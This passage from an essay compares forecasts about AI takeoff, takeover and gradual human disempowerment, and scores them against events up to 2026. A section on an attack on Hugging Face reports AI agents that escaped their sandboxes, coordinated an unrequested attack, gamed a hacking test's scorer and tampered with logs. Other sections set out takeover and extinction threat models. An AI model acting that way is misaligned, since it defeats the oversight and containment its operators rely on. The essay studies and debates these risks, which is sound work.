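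The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the posts entered the training data of later models. Another company's model, Llama 3.1 405B, could fall into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it spread largely because people found it fascinating. The case shows that a character can pass from one AI to another through the culture, but it does not yet show that this can happen without human help.

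*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world language model use, looks for smaller losses of this kind. It distinguishes taking an AI's advice, which it treats as harmless in itself, from what it calls "situational disempowerment". It also suggests how the small losses could add up. Before AI systems compete with people directly, people who work with AI will compete with people who work alone. Suppose a newspaper columnist lets an AI draft everything, publishes five times as much, and ends up expressing opinions she would not have reached by herself. If she drives slower writers out of business, readers get more of those opinions even though nobody chose them. Researchers could check for this by comparing the values expressed in work people do with AI to those in work people do alone.

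### The state

States have needed their citizens to provide money, serve as soldiers and police, and carry out the law as officials. States that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues add that in South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments that invested in education and the rule of law helped prepare the way for democracy about two generations later.

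An invented example shows how AI could change a government's reasons. The amounts are in billions a year:

| | Before AI does most work | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on people's wages and spending | 80 | 15 |
| Taxes on companies, mostly AI firms | 20 | 285 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 300 |
| Share of revenue lost if people withhold half their taxes | 40% | 2.5% |
| Extra revenue, in the long run, from spending 10 on schools | 12 | 1 |

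Before the change, even a selfish government builds schools, because they more than pay for themselves. Afterwards, schools return only a tenth of their cost, and power stations for data centres are a better investment. A tax revolt is no longer a crisis for the government, only a nuisance. If one AI company pays a third of all company tax, it can deprive the government of 95 billion by moving abroad, so ministers will take its wishes very seriously.

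The government is also three times as rich and could treat its citizens better than ever, and they can still vote it out. But a ruling party that wants to weaken elections now has less to fear, since its opponents can't cut off its money. If the police and army are automated too, there are no human officers who could refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

Political scientists study "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) extends the comparison to states that would live on taxes from AI. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little political power. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi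 king promised about $130 billion in new benefits. Rulers who don't need taxes may still pay people to stay calm if they fear a revolt, but automated surveillance and policing would reduce that fear.

Norway is a counterexample, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can evidently survive when a state gets large revenues from something other than its citizens' work. But Norwegians still do their country's work, pay much of its tax and serve in its army, so its case doesn't show what happens to a democracy that needs none of this from its citizens.

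### How losses spread

Institutions can influence one another in harmful ways, although people usually expect them to correct one another. The state regulates companies and public opinion restrains the state, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. An AI company could use its profits to win looser rules and better press, then use these to make more profit.

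Attempts to protect people can also move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes people's wages and the state replaces them with a monthly payment, people can eat, but the state gains power over them. If the state polices AI-made propaganda, it gains power over what citizens read. Giving voters more direct power would help them control the state, but would make it more important that nobody manipulates them.

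*Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a formal model of a ruling elite that can pay to change people's opinions and needs majority approval for its policies, but doesn't know which policies it will want later. The elite therefore has reason to keep the public divided, presumably because a small push can then create a new majority. When AI makes persuasion cheaper, it divides the public faster. But if two elites compete, polarization can rise or fall, because each may want to unite the public behind it to stop the other from winning people over later. The model supports the idea that cheaper persuasion changes how rulers influence public opinion, but doesn't show that it always makes things worse.

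Davidson asks why the economy, culture and the state wouldn't keep each other serving people, given that they start out doing so fairly well. Their influence on each other isn't enough to explain a decline, because each could correct the others as well as make them worse. The theory needs a cause that pushes all three away from serving people. Automation could be that cause if it made people less useful in each of them at about the same time. If the state were automated much later than the economy, citizens might still have enough power over the government to protect themselves.

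### Related theories

In Christiano's story about easy measurement, people also lose control slowly, but the AI systems fail to do what people really want. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about AI that obeys. An AI that cuts actual burglaries, not just reported ones, has done what the city asked. But if it also replaces every police officer, the city no longer needs officers who might refuse an unjust order.

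In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch emphasized competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. A *robust agent-agnostic process* runs much the same way no matter who carries out its steps. If a company replaces its manager with a wiser one who refuses to automate, a rival automates and takes the company's customers, so the replacement changes little.

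Critch and Stuart Russell later described a "production web", in which automated companies prefer to trade with other automated companies because they close deals faster. Eventually these companies supply all of one another's needs and have no business reason to keep people alive. In 2024 Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity would slowly hand over the Earth to AI and die out as a result, through pollution, exhausted resources or war. He thought the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050. Kulveit and his co-authors consider extinction possible, but their argument also covers a future in which people live comfortably but have no say in what happens.

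Hanson expects much the same course of events but is less troubled by it, because he trusts property law and regards AIs as our descendants. He does share one of the paper's concerns, warning of "cultural drift" and arguing that societies have lost some of the pressures that used to weed out harmful customs.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two ways AI could destroy civilization. She calls a risk *decisive* if the disaster is abrupt, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, and *accumulative* if smaller disruptions build up until society crosses a critical threshold. In her main example, as summarized in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic trouble and violations of rights make one another worse, society becomes less able to recover, and a further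 shock causes an irreversible collapse. Gradual disempowerment also builds up slowly, but it doesn't require a collapse, since society could keep functioning without people in charge.

The distinction matters for estimating the total risk. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses it to argue that a prominent model of how humanity might survive AI leaves out some ways a catastrophe could happen, and so needs to be more complicated.

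### If every AI obeys its user

Humans may lose influence even if AI systems do what their users want. The users could presumably tell the systems to stop this, but each user may gain from something that harms everyone.

Suppose ten companies can each gain 5 units of value by handing their management to AI, but each handover also takes 1 unit from the owners of every company through lost influence. Handing over leaves a company 4 units better off whatever the others do, so an honest AI adviser will recommend it. If all ten take the advice, each gains 5 units but loses 10, which leaves it 5 units worse off than if none had.

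Better advisers could also help the companies agree to hold back. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors says the main uncertainty is whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. For example, small states in an arms race might send brilliant AI diplomats who work out a treaty. Or the diplomats might rush to make threats they can't withdraw, while states with weaker AI refuse any complicated deal in case it is a trap.

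Davidson thinks the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China could coordinate to keep their power. They deal with one another repeatedly, and if alignment is solved, a truthful AI can warn them when they are about to lose it. He can see how most people might lose their power to this small group, but not how the group would lose its own. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

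Kulveit replied that the AI systems in a government would serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. If they served the American state, the president would merely approve what they proposed. If they served the president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship, which citizens and officials would resist. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals. Another co-author suggested that some leaders would knowingly agree to let their AI take over after a hundred years in exchange for wealth and power until then.

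Davidson is more persuasive about the people at the top, although his few dozen people would have to trust each other. He acknowledges a serious obstacle, which is that one country's AI would need to inspect the other's code and training data before relying on a treaty, and neither country would let an unverified foreign AI do that. His objection offers little comfort to everyone else, because a person with no job, no savings and a worthless vote has lost her influence whether it went to a machine or to a billionaire.

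### Capital income and redistribution

People who lose their wages can still own property. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, he and Hanson both expect competition to keep them low, and governments could tax them. This would leave a small part of humanity very rich.

The replies concern whether human owners could keep their wealth and whether it would still give them power. Beren Millidge, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, notes that English landowners held most of the wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost their position to entrepreneurs. One co-author adds that most Americans and Canadians have had no legal way to buy shares in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A commenter fairly replied that the law excludes AI systems at least as firmly, so this barrier gives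 rich people an advantage over poor people but gives AI systems none over humans. Anthropic has since prepared a share offering.

Ownership also depends on the state. Someone who loses her savings can recover if she can still work, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If everyone lives on investments, everyone is as vulnerable as the pensioner.

Kulveit's other reply is that human shareholders could remain owners in name but lose control. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from offices that collected customs for the king in about the thirteenth century. The king then had a large say in how to raise and spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer decides what happens to the money.

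A commenter objected that English kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after a civil war, and James II lost his throne when he defied Parliament. Later kings gave up their remaining powers partly because they knew what had happened to those two. On this reading, the history of the monarchy looks more like an AI takeover followed by surrenders. The commenter granted that ideas also played a part, since kings and nobles read writers such as Voltaire who argued against their privileges, and some came to agree.

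Redistribution could at least deal with the poverty. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models two groups of workers, one whose wages rise with AI and one whose wages fall. Because total output grows, a tax on the first group can pay for a subsidy that leaves both groups better off. This result depends on some workers gaining. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a more extreme case, in which machines do every valuable task better than people, and finds it highly plausible that workers would become poorer relative to the owners of capital and AI. Taxes would then have to fall mainly on the owners, who would also be best able to fight them.

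Redistribution can work economically, but that doesn't explain why a government would continue it. Davidson proposes giving everyone a share of AI tax revenue, requiring them by law to invest it, and letting them spend only the returns. People would have an income without asking the state for money every year. This is better than a monthly payment that a minister can cancel, but a government that no longer feared its citizens could still confiscate their investments.

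### Advice people want to hear

AI advisers can only help people who use honest ones. In Davidson's own best case for gradual disempowerment, people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so companies stop selling systems that don't. Governments want AI that makes their rivalry with other countries look reasonable. Most people then hear that everything is fine and treat the few who disagree as political enemies.

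Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected but still thinks it unlikely. He argues that customers will demand truthful answers wherever they can check them, and that this honesty may carry over to questions they can't check. He adds that culture often changes because old people die, which might happen much less if people live very long. One co-author replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, when they stop working and lose touch with decision-makers, and that almost everybody could end up in this position.

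Rich human customers might still shape culture by refusing to pay for things that harm them. Kulveit answers that culture largely determines what customers want. He mentions anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money. These accounts influence right-wing debate in the United States, including the views of much richer people.

The commenter who wrote about the kings expects pro-human content to do better than this suggests. The court put up with Voltaire's opinions because he had few equally witty opponents. With advanced AI, even a movement with 1% of the resources might make content about as entertaining as its rivals', and people would then pick the message they preferred. This seems plausible for films and jokes, but such content would help less if most people got their news and advice from a single AI assistant.

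### Resistance

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the theory leaves out politics. He says Kulveit and Kasirzadeh describe only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. He expects similar resistance from people who lose their jobs to AI, many of them skilled professionals who know how to organize. Others will depend on the AI industry for their living and defend it. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to develop differently, so a loss of influence in one region need not become global.

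His examples partly support the theory he criticizes. The machine-breakers lost, but workers did better later, when they formed unions in factories that couldn't run without them. The writers had power in 2023 because the studios still needed them for scripts. If AI removes the need for workers, protesters have to rely on votes and disruption alone. Countries that protect their people could also fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the most powerful economies would then be those whose citizens had the least influence.

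Still, the timing supports Jedlička's view. AI will probably take many people's jobs before it can run an army or prevent a revolution, and until then angry voters will still have power. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that people are starving while the country builds gold statues to AI gods. A mild loss of influence is harder to campaign against, especially if people are getting richer, so the theory is more believable about relative than about absolute disempowerment.

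Davidson concludes that most of the work can wait until the problem is easier to see, a view close to Hanson's. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, treats politics as a safeguard, arguing that humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But if Kulveit and his co-authors are right, that power will be weakest when people most need it, so waiting is safe only if the warning signs come early.

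### Willing delegation

Davidson also argues that handing decisions to AI need not be bad. He says humans are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might govern better, so refusing to let it could be a grave mistake. He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

Whether people can reverse a decision to delegate seems more important than how much they delegate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and permanently having no realistic way to restore it. By this definition, dependence alone isn't enough. Someone who lets a doctor manage her treatment depends on the doctor but can find another one. A country that lets AI run its courts is in a similar position if it can still appoint competent human judges. After fifty years without human lawyers, it might have the legal right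 to appoint human judges but nobody fit for the job.

Matthew Barnett, one of Yudkowsky's critics at Mechanize, suggests in a comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* that a peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He notes that the aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution and that hardly anyone now thinks this was a disaster.

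But aristocrats lost their privileges to other people and remained citizens with the same rights as everyone else. Their descendants could vote, take jobs and run for office. Humans who lost power to AI might have no such rights, and they could not be sure that the AIs ruling them felt anything at all. Kulveit and colleagues would consider the loss enormous even if nobody became poorer, because humanity could no longer choose what to do with its resources. Someone who cares only about how well people live, or who values AI lives as highly as human ones, could accept every step of their argument and still not consider the loss enormous.

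## How the predictions have fared since 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky began arguing about AI in 2008, and Christiano joined in ten years later, so people can now compare some of their expectations with events. Most of the record consists of explanations given afterwards, which are much weaker evidence than probabilities stated in advance, because a clever person can make almost any known outcome fit a theory.

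The four positions led people to expect different things:

- Yudkowsky expected a good basic design to matter more than accumulated knowledge, and self-improvement to carry one system far ahead of the rest.
- Hanson expected accumulated knowledge and specialized parts from many companies to matter more than design, so that no laboratory would get far ahead.
- Christiano expected steady progress, enormous investment and large economic effects before AI could take over.
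- Kulveit and colleagues expected companies and governments to replace people wherever AI does a job better or more cheaply. They published in January 2025, so there is less than two years of evidence to test them against.

Christiano's and Yudkowsky's predictions are especially hard to tell apart. Astral Codex Ten notes that Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everyone suddenly dies, so the two views predict the same thing until then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Christiano gives steady progress in any year a 95% chance and Yudkowsky gives it 90%. After five steady years, someone who started at 50% on each view should still give Yudkowsky's 43%.

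### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, without human games or hand-designed features. It ran on four of Google's AI chips and became superhuman after three days.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence against Hanson. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and the program played better without any of it. Hanson had expected AI companies to depend on parts from many other companies, but DeepMind's program was simple and needed few such parts. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than all professionals, without any self-improvement.

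Yudkowsky had not predicted this, and he admits that he "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". His reading is still plausible, because Hanson had expected the need for accumulated knowledge to slow AI down.

Hanson replied that he had never denied that a simple program could beat people at one task. Computers have long sorted lists and fitted lines to data better than people can. The issue for him was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the economy. He expected such broad ability to need complicated combinations of many tools, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as only one more tool. This is a good answer about Go, but it doesn't specify what evidence would count against his view, and Yudkowsky asked what could change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending".

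### The citation test

Hanson answered a few months later with a test that needed only existing data. In every field, a few papers get many citations and most get few. If you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, most fields produce nearly the same curve. If machine learning advances in unusually big steps, its recent papers should depart from that curve, with a few of them getting a larger share of the citations. Hanson predicted they would not depart from it by much. He also suggested looking at the value of patents.

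He made this prediction without doing the count, so it is evidence only of what he believed. The count might not settle much anyway. A paper collects thousands of citations because other researchers use it, and a laboratory that publishes its best idea gives away most of its lead. The Transformer was a big advance, and every major AI company adopted it. A laboratory with an idea that could put it far ahead of the others would more likely keep it secret, so a count of citations would miss it.

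### Scaling without self-improvement

Language models were a better test of the 2008 arguments than Go was, because they can do many kinds of task. Hanson had said in his 2017 reply that once broadly capable AI systems existed, their complexity would help show whether broad ability needs complicated designs.

So far this evidence has gone against Hanson. In *Foom Update* he described the models of 2022 as the product of relatively simple designs, basic algorithms and very large datasets, and granted that they did impressively well on a wide range of tasks. But he considered them only weak evidence about much more advanced AI, which he still thought was a long way off. He also pointed out that they had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", which counted against Yudkowsky, who had expected self-improvement to drive rapid progress.

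Yudkowsky nevertheless thought that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was, on what he called the "Eliezer-Robin spectrum". Simple designs had produced general abilities, and those abilities grew quickly when companies added computing power. He found this an unpleasant surprise. He also concluded, closer to Christiano's view, that if AI can reach human level or somewhat beyond without self-improvement, people might live with such systems for a while before any foom begins. He wasn't sure that such a period would help.

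Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about several things at once, so a single spectrum is a poor way to score their debate. Yudkowsky was closer to right about how simple a capable system could be, and Hanson about self-improvement, at least up to 2022. Language models partly reverse the lesson of AlphaGo Zero about accumulated knowledge, since they learn from huge collections of human writing. Yudkowsky's 2017 remark that "our accumulated skills are crap" describes human skill at Go much better than it describes the writing that made language models useful.

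Hanson's worst forecasts are about timing. In 2017 he still estimated from past rates of progress that human-level AI might take centuries. Nine years is too short to fully score that forecast, but anyone who relied on it would have been badly prepared for the agents that companies sell today.

### The olympiad bet

The clearest forecast concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly competition in which school students attempt six hard problems over two days. About 8% of contestants win gold.

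In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky were looking for something they disagreed about and settled on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano published the terms the next February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). The AI had to be built before the competition and win gold under its time limits in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually problem 6 under his rule, in one of those years.

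Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility, measured in bits. The winner's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened divided by the probability the other man gave it. If an AI won gold, the ratio would be 16/8 = 2, and Yudkowsky would score one bit. If no AI did, the ratio would be 92/84, and Christiano would score about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted them equally could trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano if an AI won gold. Christiano first recommended this update, then withdrew it as a general rule because neither of them had thought very carefully about the olympiad.

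In 2025 he explained how he would judge the result on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold. The system had to exist before 15 July 2025 and finish each day's problems within four and a half hours. It could submit only one proof per problem and would get no partial credit. A company could not report the best of a hundred separate attempts. Shortly before the results, traders put the chance of gold at 45%.

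Google DeepMind and OpenAI then announced gold-medal scores, Google DeepMind in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). OpenAI said, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, that its model earned 35 of 42 points and that three former medallists independently graded each proof. Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 but not problem 6. A commenter on Christiano's post reports that the market resolved yes, with Christiano confirming. Neither system was publicly available at the time, and a related Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), resolved no.

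So Yudkowsky won one bit, although he too had thought gold unlikely. One trader reported in 2022 having pushed the market's estimate down from 58% to 40%. Under the bet's scoring, a forecast of 40% would have beaten Yudkowsky's by 1.3 bits, a wider margin than Yudkowsky's over Christiano.

Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to around 40%. But he said the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded industries, because few people had invested in programs that prove theorems. His explanation in 2025 was that people overestimate how hard tasks in their own field are, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the forecast he disagreed with most. He added that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile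 of what he had expected.

The choice of problems also mattered. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, uses difficulty ratings from Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems that the systems solved were rated 25 or below, and the sixth was rated 50. Earlier AI systems had already solved problems rated 30 and 40 in other competitions. Since 2000, only one other olympiad has had as many problems rated 25 or below. With one more hard problem, the same systems might have missed gold, and Christiano would then have won. Epoch AI was more impressed by the systems' reliability, since they wrote five proofs without a logical gap and had only one chance at each.

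Progress in mathematics has been faster than many specialists expected. An OpenAI researcher recalled that in 2021 he had forecast a score of 30% by July 2025 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and had thought everyone else was too optimistic. But fast progress can still be smooth, and a medal shows only whether a system reached a threshold, not how gradually it improved.

### The gap between rivals

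Hanson expected rival laboratories to stay close together, and since early 2024 they have. Epoch AI combines dozens of tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for as long as four months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and Epoch's count in the summer of 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

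A separate index shows similar results. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 57. Six laboratories had a model above 50, up from two in early June.

Models that anyone can download are not far behind either. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on its index. The size of the gap depends on what one measures:

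- In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.
- *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.
- Epoch AI finds that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

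These gaps are still short, which supports Hanson's view. However, the indexes mostly cover models that companies have released. When OpenAI announced its olympiad result, it said it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. A company could therefore hold a private lead for longer than most models spend at the top of the public index.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need a long lead in calendar time either. If self-improvement took days, a rival four months behind would be much too late. The figures therefore support Hanson's account of ordinary progress, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen once AI systems do all the research. They also fit *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that close competition pushes companies to replace people.

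### Smooth curves

Christiano expected smooth progress, and on Epoch's index it has been fairly smooth. Epoch scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Since April 2024 the best score has risen about 15 points a year, and a straight line explains 94% of the variation.

But nobody knows how a point on this index translates into real-world effects. The same problem came up in 2021, when Matthew Barnett noted that OpenAI's early GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard measure of how well a program predicts text. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody could have said in advance which scores on that measure would make a model useful. What people could do with the models changed suddenly, even though the scores had improved gradually.

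Yudkowsky compared the gradualist argument to a shell game, in which people point to a smooth curve and then promise that something different will be smooth too. He expects that even if AI destroys the world, somebody could look back and find smooth curves underneath. Christiano answered that he would happily forecast revenue, jobs or any benchmark, and asked Yudkowsky to propose something better if those were the wrong measures. That's a fair request, since people can't test a theory in advance if it allows any curve before the disaster.

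METR's time horizons use a more natural unit, the time skilled people need for the tasks an AI system can complete. This makes progress easier to picture, but it doesn't show how long a task an AI would have to manage before it could take over. The steady index is therefore only slight evidence for Christiano.

### AI that helps to build AI

Christiano argued that before any AI is great at improving AI, some AI will be mediocre at it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky replied that the mediocre AI might come only a month earlier, or even an hour.

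Christiano was right on this point if helping a researcher write code counts as mediocre self-improvement. Programmers were using an early version of Codex, OpenAI's coding system, by 2022, and more than four years later companies have not fully automated AI research. Yudkowsky could reply that he never meant coding tools, and that the relevant kind of AI is only now arriving.

AI help with coding seems to be growing. In *Contributions to OpenAI's Codex codebase show signs of AI uplift* (2026), written for Epoch AI, Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa found that people working on Codex added very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later.

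This is useful evidence because it comes from outside the company and from records of actual work. It doesn't show that AI research became four times as fast. Programmers may have more AI-written code to add without having more good ideas, and experiments still need computing power. Better staff or a change in how people divide their work could also explain part of the increase. Anthropic also told investors that it may "imminently" see dramatically accelerated progress, but a company about to sell shares has reason to sound impressive.

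The figures fit Christiano's expectation that automation would arrive in stages. They also weaken Hanson's 2022 observation, since AI systems now do part of the work that improves them. The foom argument depends on whether each round of improvement will be larger or smaller than the last, which can't yet be determined from these figures.

### The economy

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed whether investors would put hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars into AI before anyone built superintelligence. Christiano expected this, and Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical because he thought regulators would keep the most profitable uses off the market. Investment has since become enormous, which supports Christiano's prediction.

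Yudkowsky had also named some events that he thought were likelier on Christiano's view than on his own:

- ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year;
- a company spending $10 trillion to train one AI model;
- the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends.

Christiano rejected the first two as descriptions of his view. He responded to the third with a forecast, which appears in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, of a 25% chance that before 2045 automation would cause the economy to grow by more than 10% in each of four consecutive years. Four years of exactly 10% growth would make the economy 46% larger, so this condition is much easier to meet than the four-year doubling in his definition of a slow takeoff.

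Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to turn their disagreement into a bet, because in most scenarios where Yudkowsky won, the world would be about to end. Christiano suggested paying Yudkowsky early if, for example, growth jumped from below 10% one year to 50% the next, but admitted that this was unsatisfying.

World output still grows at nearly 3% a year, which is not evidence against any of the positions, since none required faster growth by 2026. Workers' share of income, or the share of government revenue that comes from taxing them, would be better evidence for or against *Gradual Disempowerment*.

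### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills when the agents broke into Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe a several-day attack that the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

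The agents ran in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain each one. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary of the investigation that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

This closely resembles Christiano's worry about systems that pursue what is easy to measure. The agents' efforts centred on a test score, and there is no sign that they wanted to rule anything. Yudkowsky's expectation that AIs would cooperate against people also gains some support, since about 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had asked for, though all of them came from one company. At least one agent called another's uploads malicious and refused to take part, according to a forum discussion of the investigation.

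Each camp can fit the incident to its own view. Soares treats it as a warning about much stronger systems, and Christiano thinks it unfolded in nearly the same way an attempted takeover would. Someone who shares Hanson's view could call it a damaging failure of supervision, the kind that testing, lawsuits and competition eventually correct. That reading is harder to accept because OpenAI has so much money and expertise, yet its separate sandboxes did not keep its agents apart.

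The attack gave people the kind of early warning Christiano expected, and some have listened. The writer Robert Wright told Shapira that the swarm of agents was mostly responsible for the public pressure felt by the AI industry and the Trump administration. Others doubt that outsiders have learned enough. One critic in the forum discussion objected that OpenAI had severely restricted the investigators' access while taking full credit for an independent investigation. He wanted them to have the kind of access that American accident investigators get after a plane crash.

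### Which predictions the facts favour

| Fact | When the prediction was made | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days | Yudkowsky explained it afterwards and had bet against such speed | Yudkowsky over Hanson on simple designs, but only for a narrow task |
| Language models gained broad abilities from simple designs | Hanson named this kind of evidence in 2017 | Yudkowsky over Hanson |
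| They did so without improving themselves, up to 2022 | Both took positions in 2008 | Hanson over Yudkowsky |
| Citations in machine learning | Hanson made a forecast without doing the count | None |
| AI won olympiad gold in 2025 | Both gave odds by February 2022 | Yudkowsky over Christiano, by one bit |
| AI failed at the hardest olympiad problem in 2025 | Christiano gave success in 2022–2025 a 4% chance; Yudkowsky gave no figure | None |
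| The lead on Epoch's index changed 17 times | Hanson expected close rivals in 2008 | Hanson, for progress before self-improvement |
| Epoch's index has risen steadily since April 2024 | Christiano expected smooth progress in 2018 | Christiano, slightly |
| AI helps programmers more each year but has not replaced them | Christiano expected gradual automation in 2018 | Christiano, if writing code counts as self-improvement |
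| Investment in AI became enormous | Christiano expected it in 2021 | Christiano over Yudkowsky |
| World output grows at nearly 3% a year | No position required faster growth by 2026 | None |
| About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face together | All camps explained it afterwards | Yudkowsky and Christiano over Hanson on whether owners can supervise AI; none on takeoff |

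## Six questions on which the positions differ

The record to late 2026 favours Yudkowsky on some points and Hanson or Christiano on others. Six separate questions cover most of the dispute:

1. Does ability jump? To answer, compare each new system with the slightly weaker ones that came before it.
2. Does one project or system pull far ahead? The comparison here is with rivals at the same date.
3. How fast does the world change once AI can replace most workers? The clock starts when AI becomes able to do so, however late that is.
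4. Do AI systems come to act against their makers? An AI that pads a bill does so, and so does one that kills everyone, so a useful answer says how far they go.
5. Can people see failures and fix them in time? They may see a failure clearly and still be unable to reverse it.
6. Which outcomes count as a catastrophe? This is partly a question about what matters, so two people who expect exactly the same future can answer it differently.

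When such AI will arrive is a separate question. Suppose two people agree on all six questions, and both put the chance of a prompt catastrophe at 30% once AI can replace most workers. One gives a 50% chance that AI can do so by 2035, and the other gives 5%. Their p(doom) figures for 2035 will be 15% and 1.5%, so they will sound like opponents although they differ only on timing. A person can also expect such AI soon without being alarmed. Prakash Narayanan, the former investment banker, expects self-improving AI within a year and still puts his p(doom) near zero.

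### Where each position stands

In this table, "inferred" means the placement is based on the person's other arguments rather than a direct answer. "Not needed" means the argument works whatever the answer to the question is.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Kulveit and colleagues | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does ability jump? | Probably | Probably not | Very unlikely | Not needed | Possible, but it matters little |
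| Does one project pull far ahead? | Yes | Probably not (inferred) | No | Not needed | No (inferred) |
| How fast is change after AI can replace most workers? | Perhaps days (inferred) | Years, perhaps months | Output doubles every few months | Not needed | Decades, and they doubt AI will make human labour superfluous |
| Do AIs act against their makers? | Almost certainly | About an even chance of takeover if nobody works to prevent it | Much as disloyal employees do | Not needed | "Speculative", with no probability |
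| Can people see and fix failures in time? | No | Many of them, perhaps not the last | Yes | Perhaps not, even if people notice | Yes |
| What counts as a catastrophe? | Extinction, or a future without value (inferred) | Takeover, mass death or a permanent dystopia | Mass killing or theft, but not losing first place (inferred) | Permanent loss of influence, even in comfort | Extinction or collapse (inferred) |

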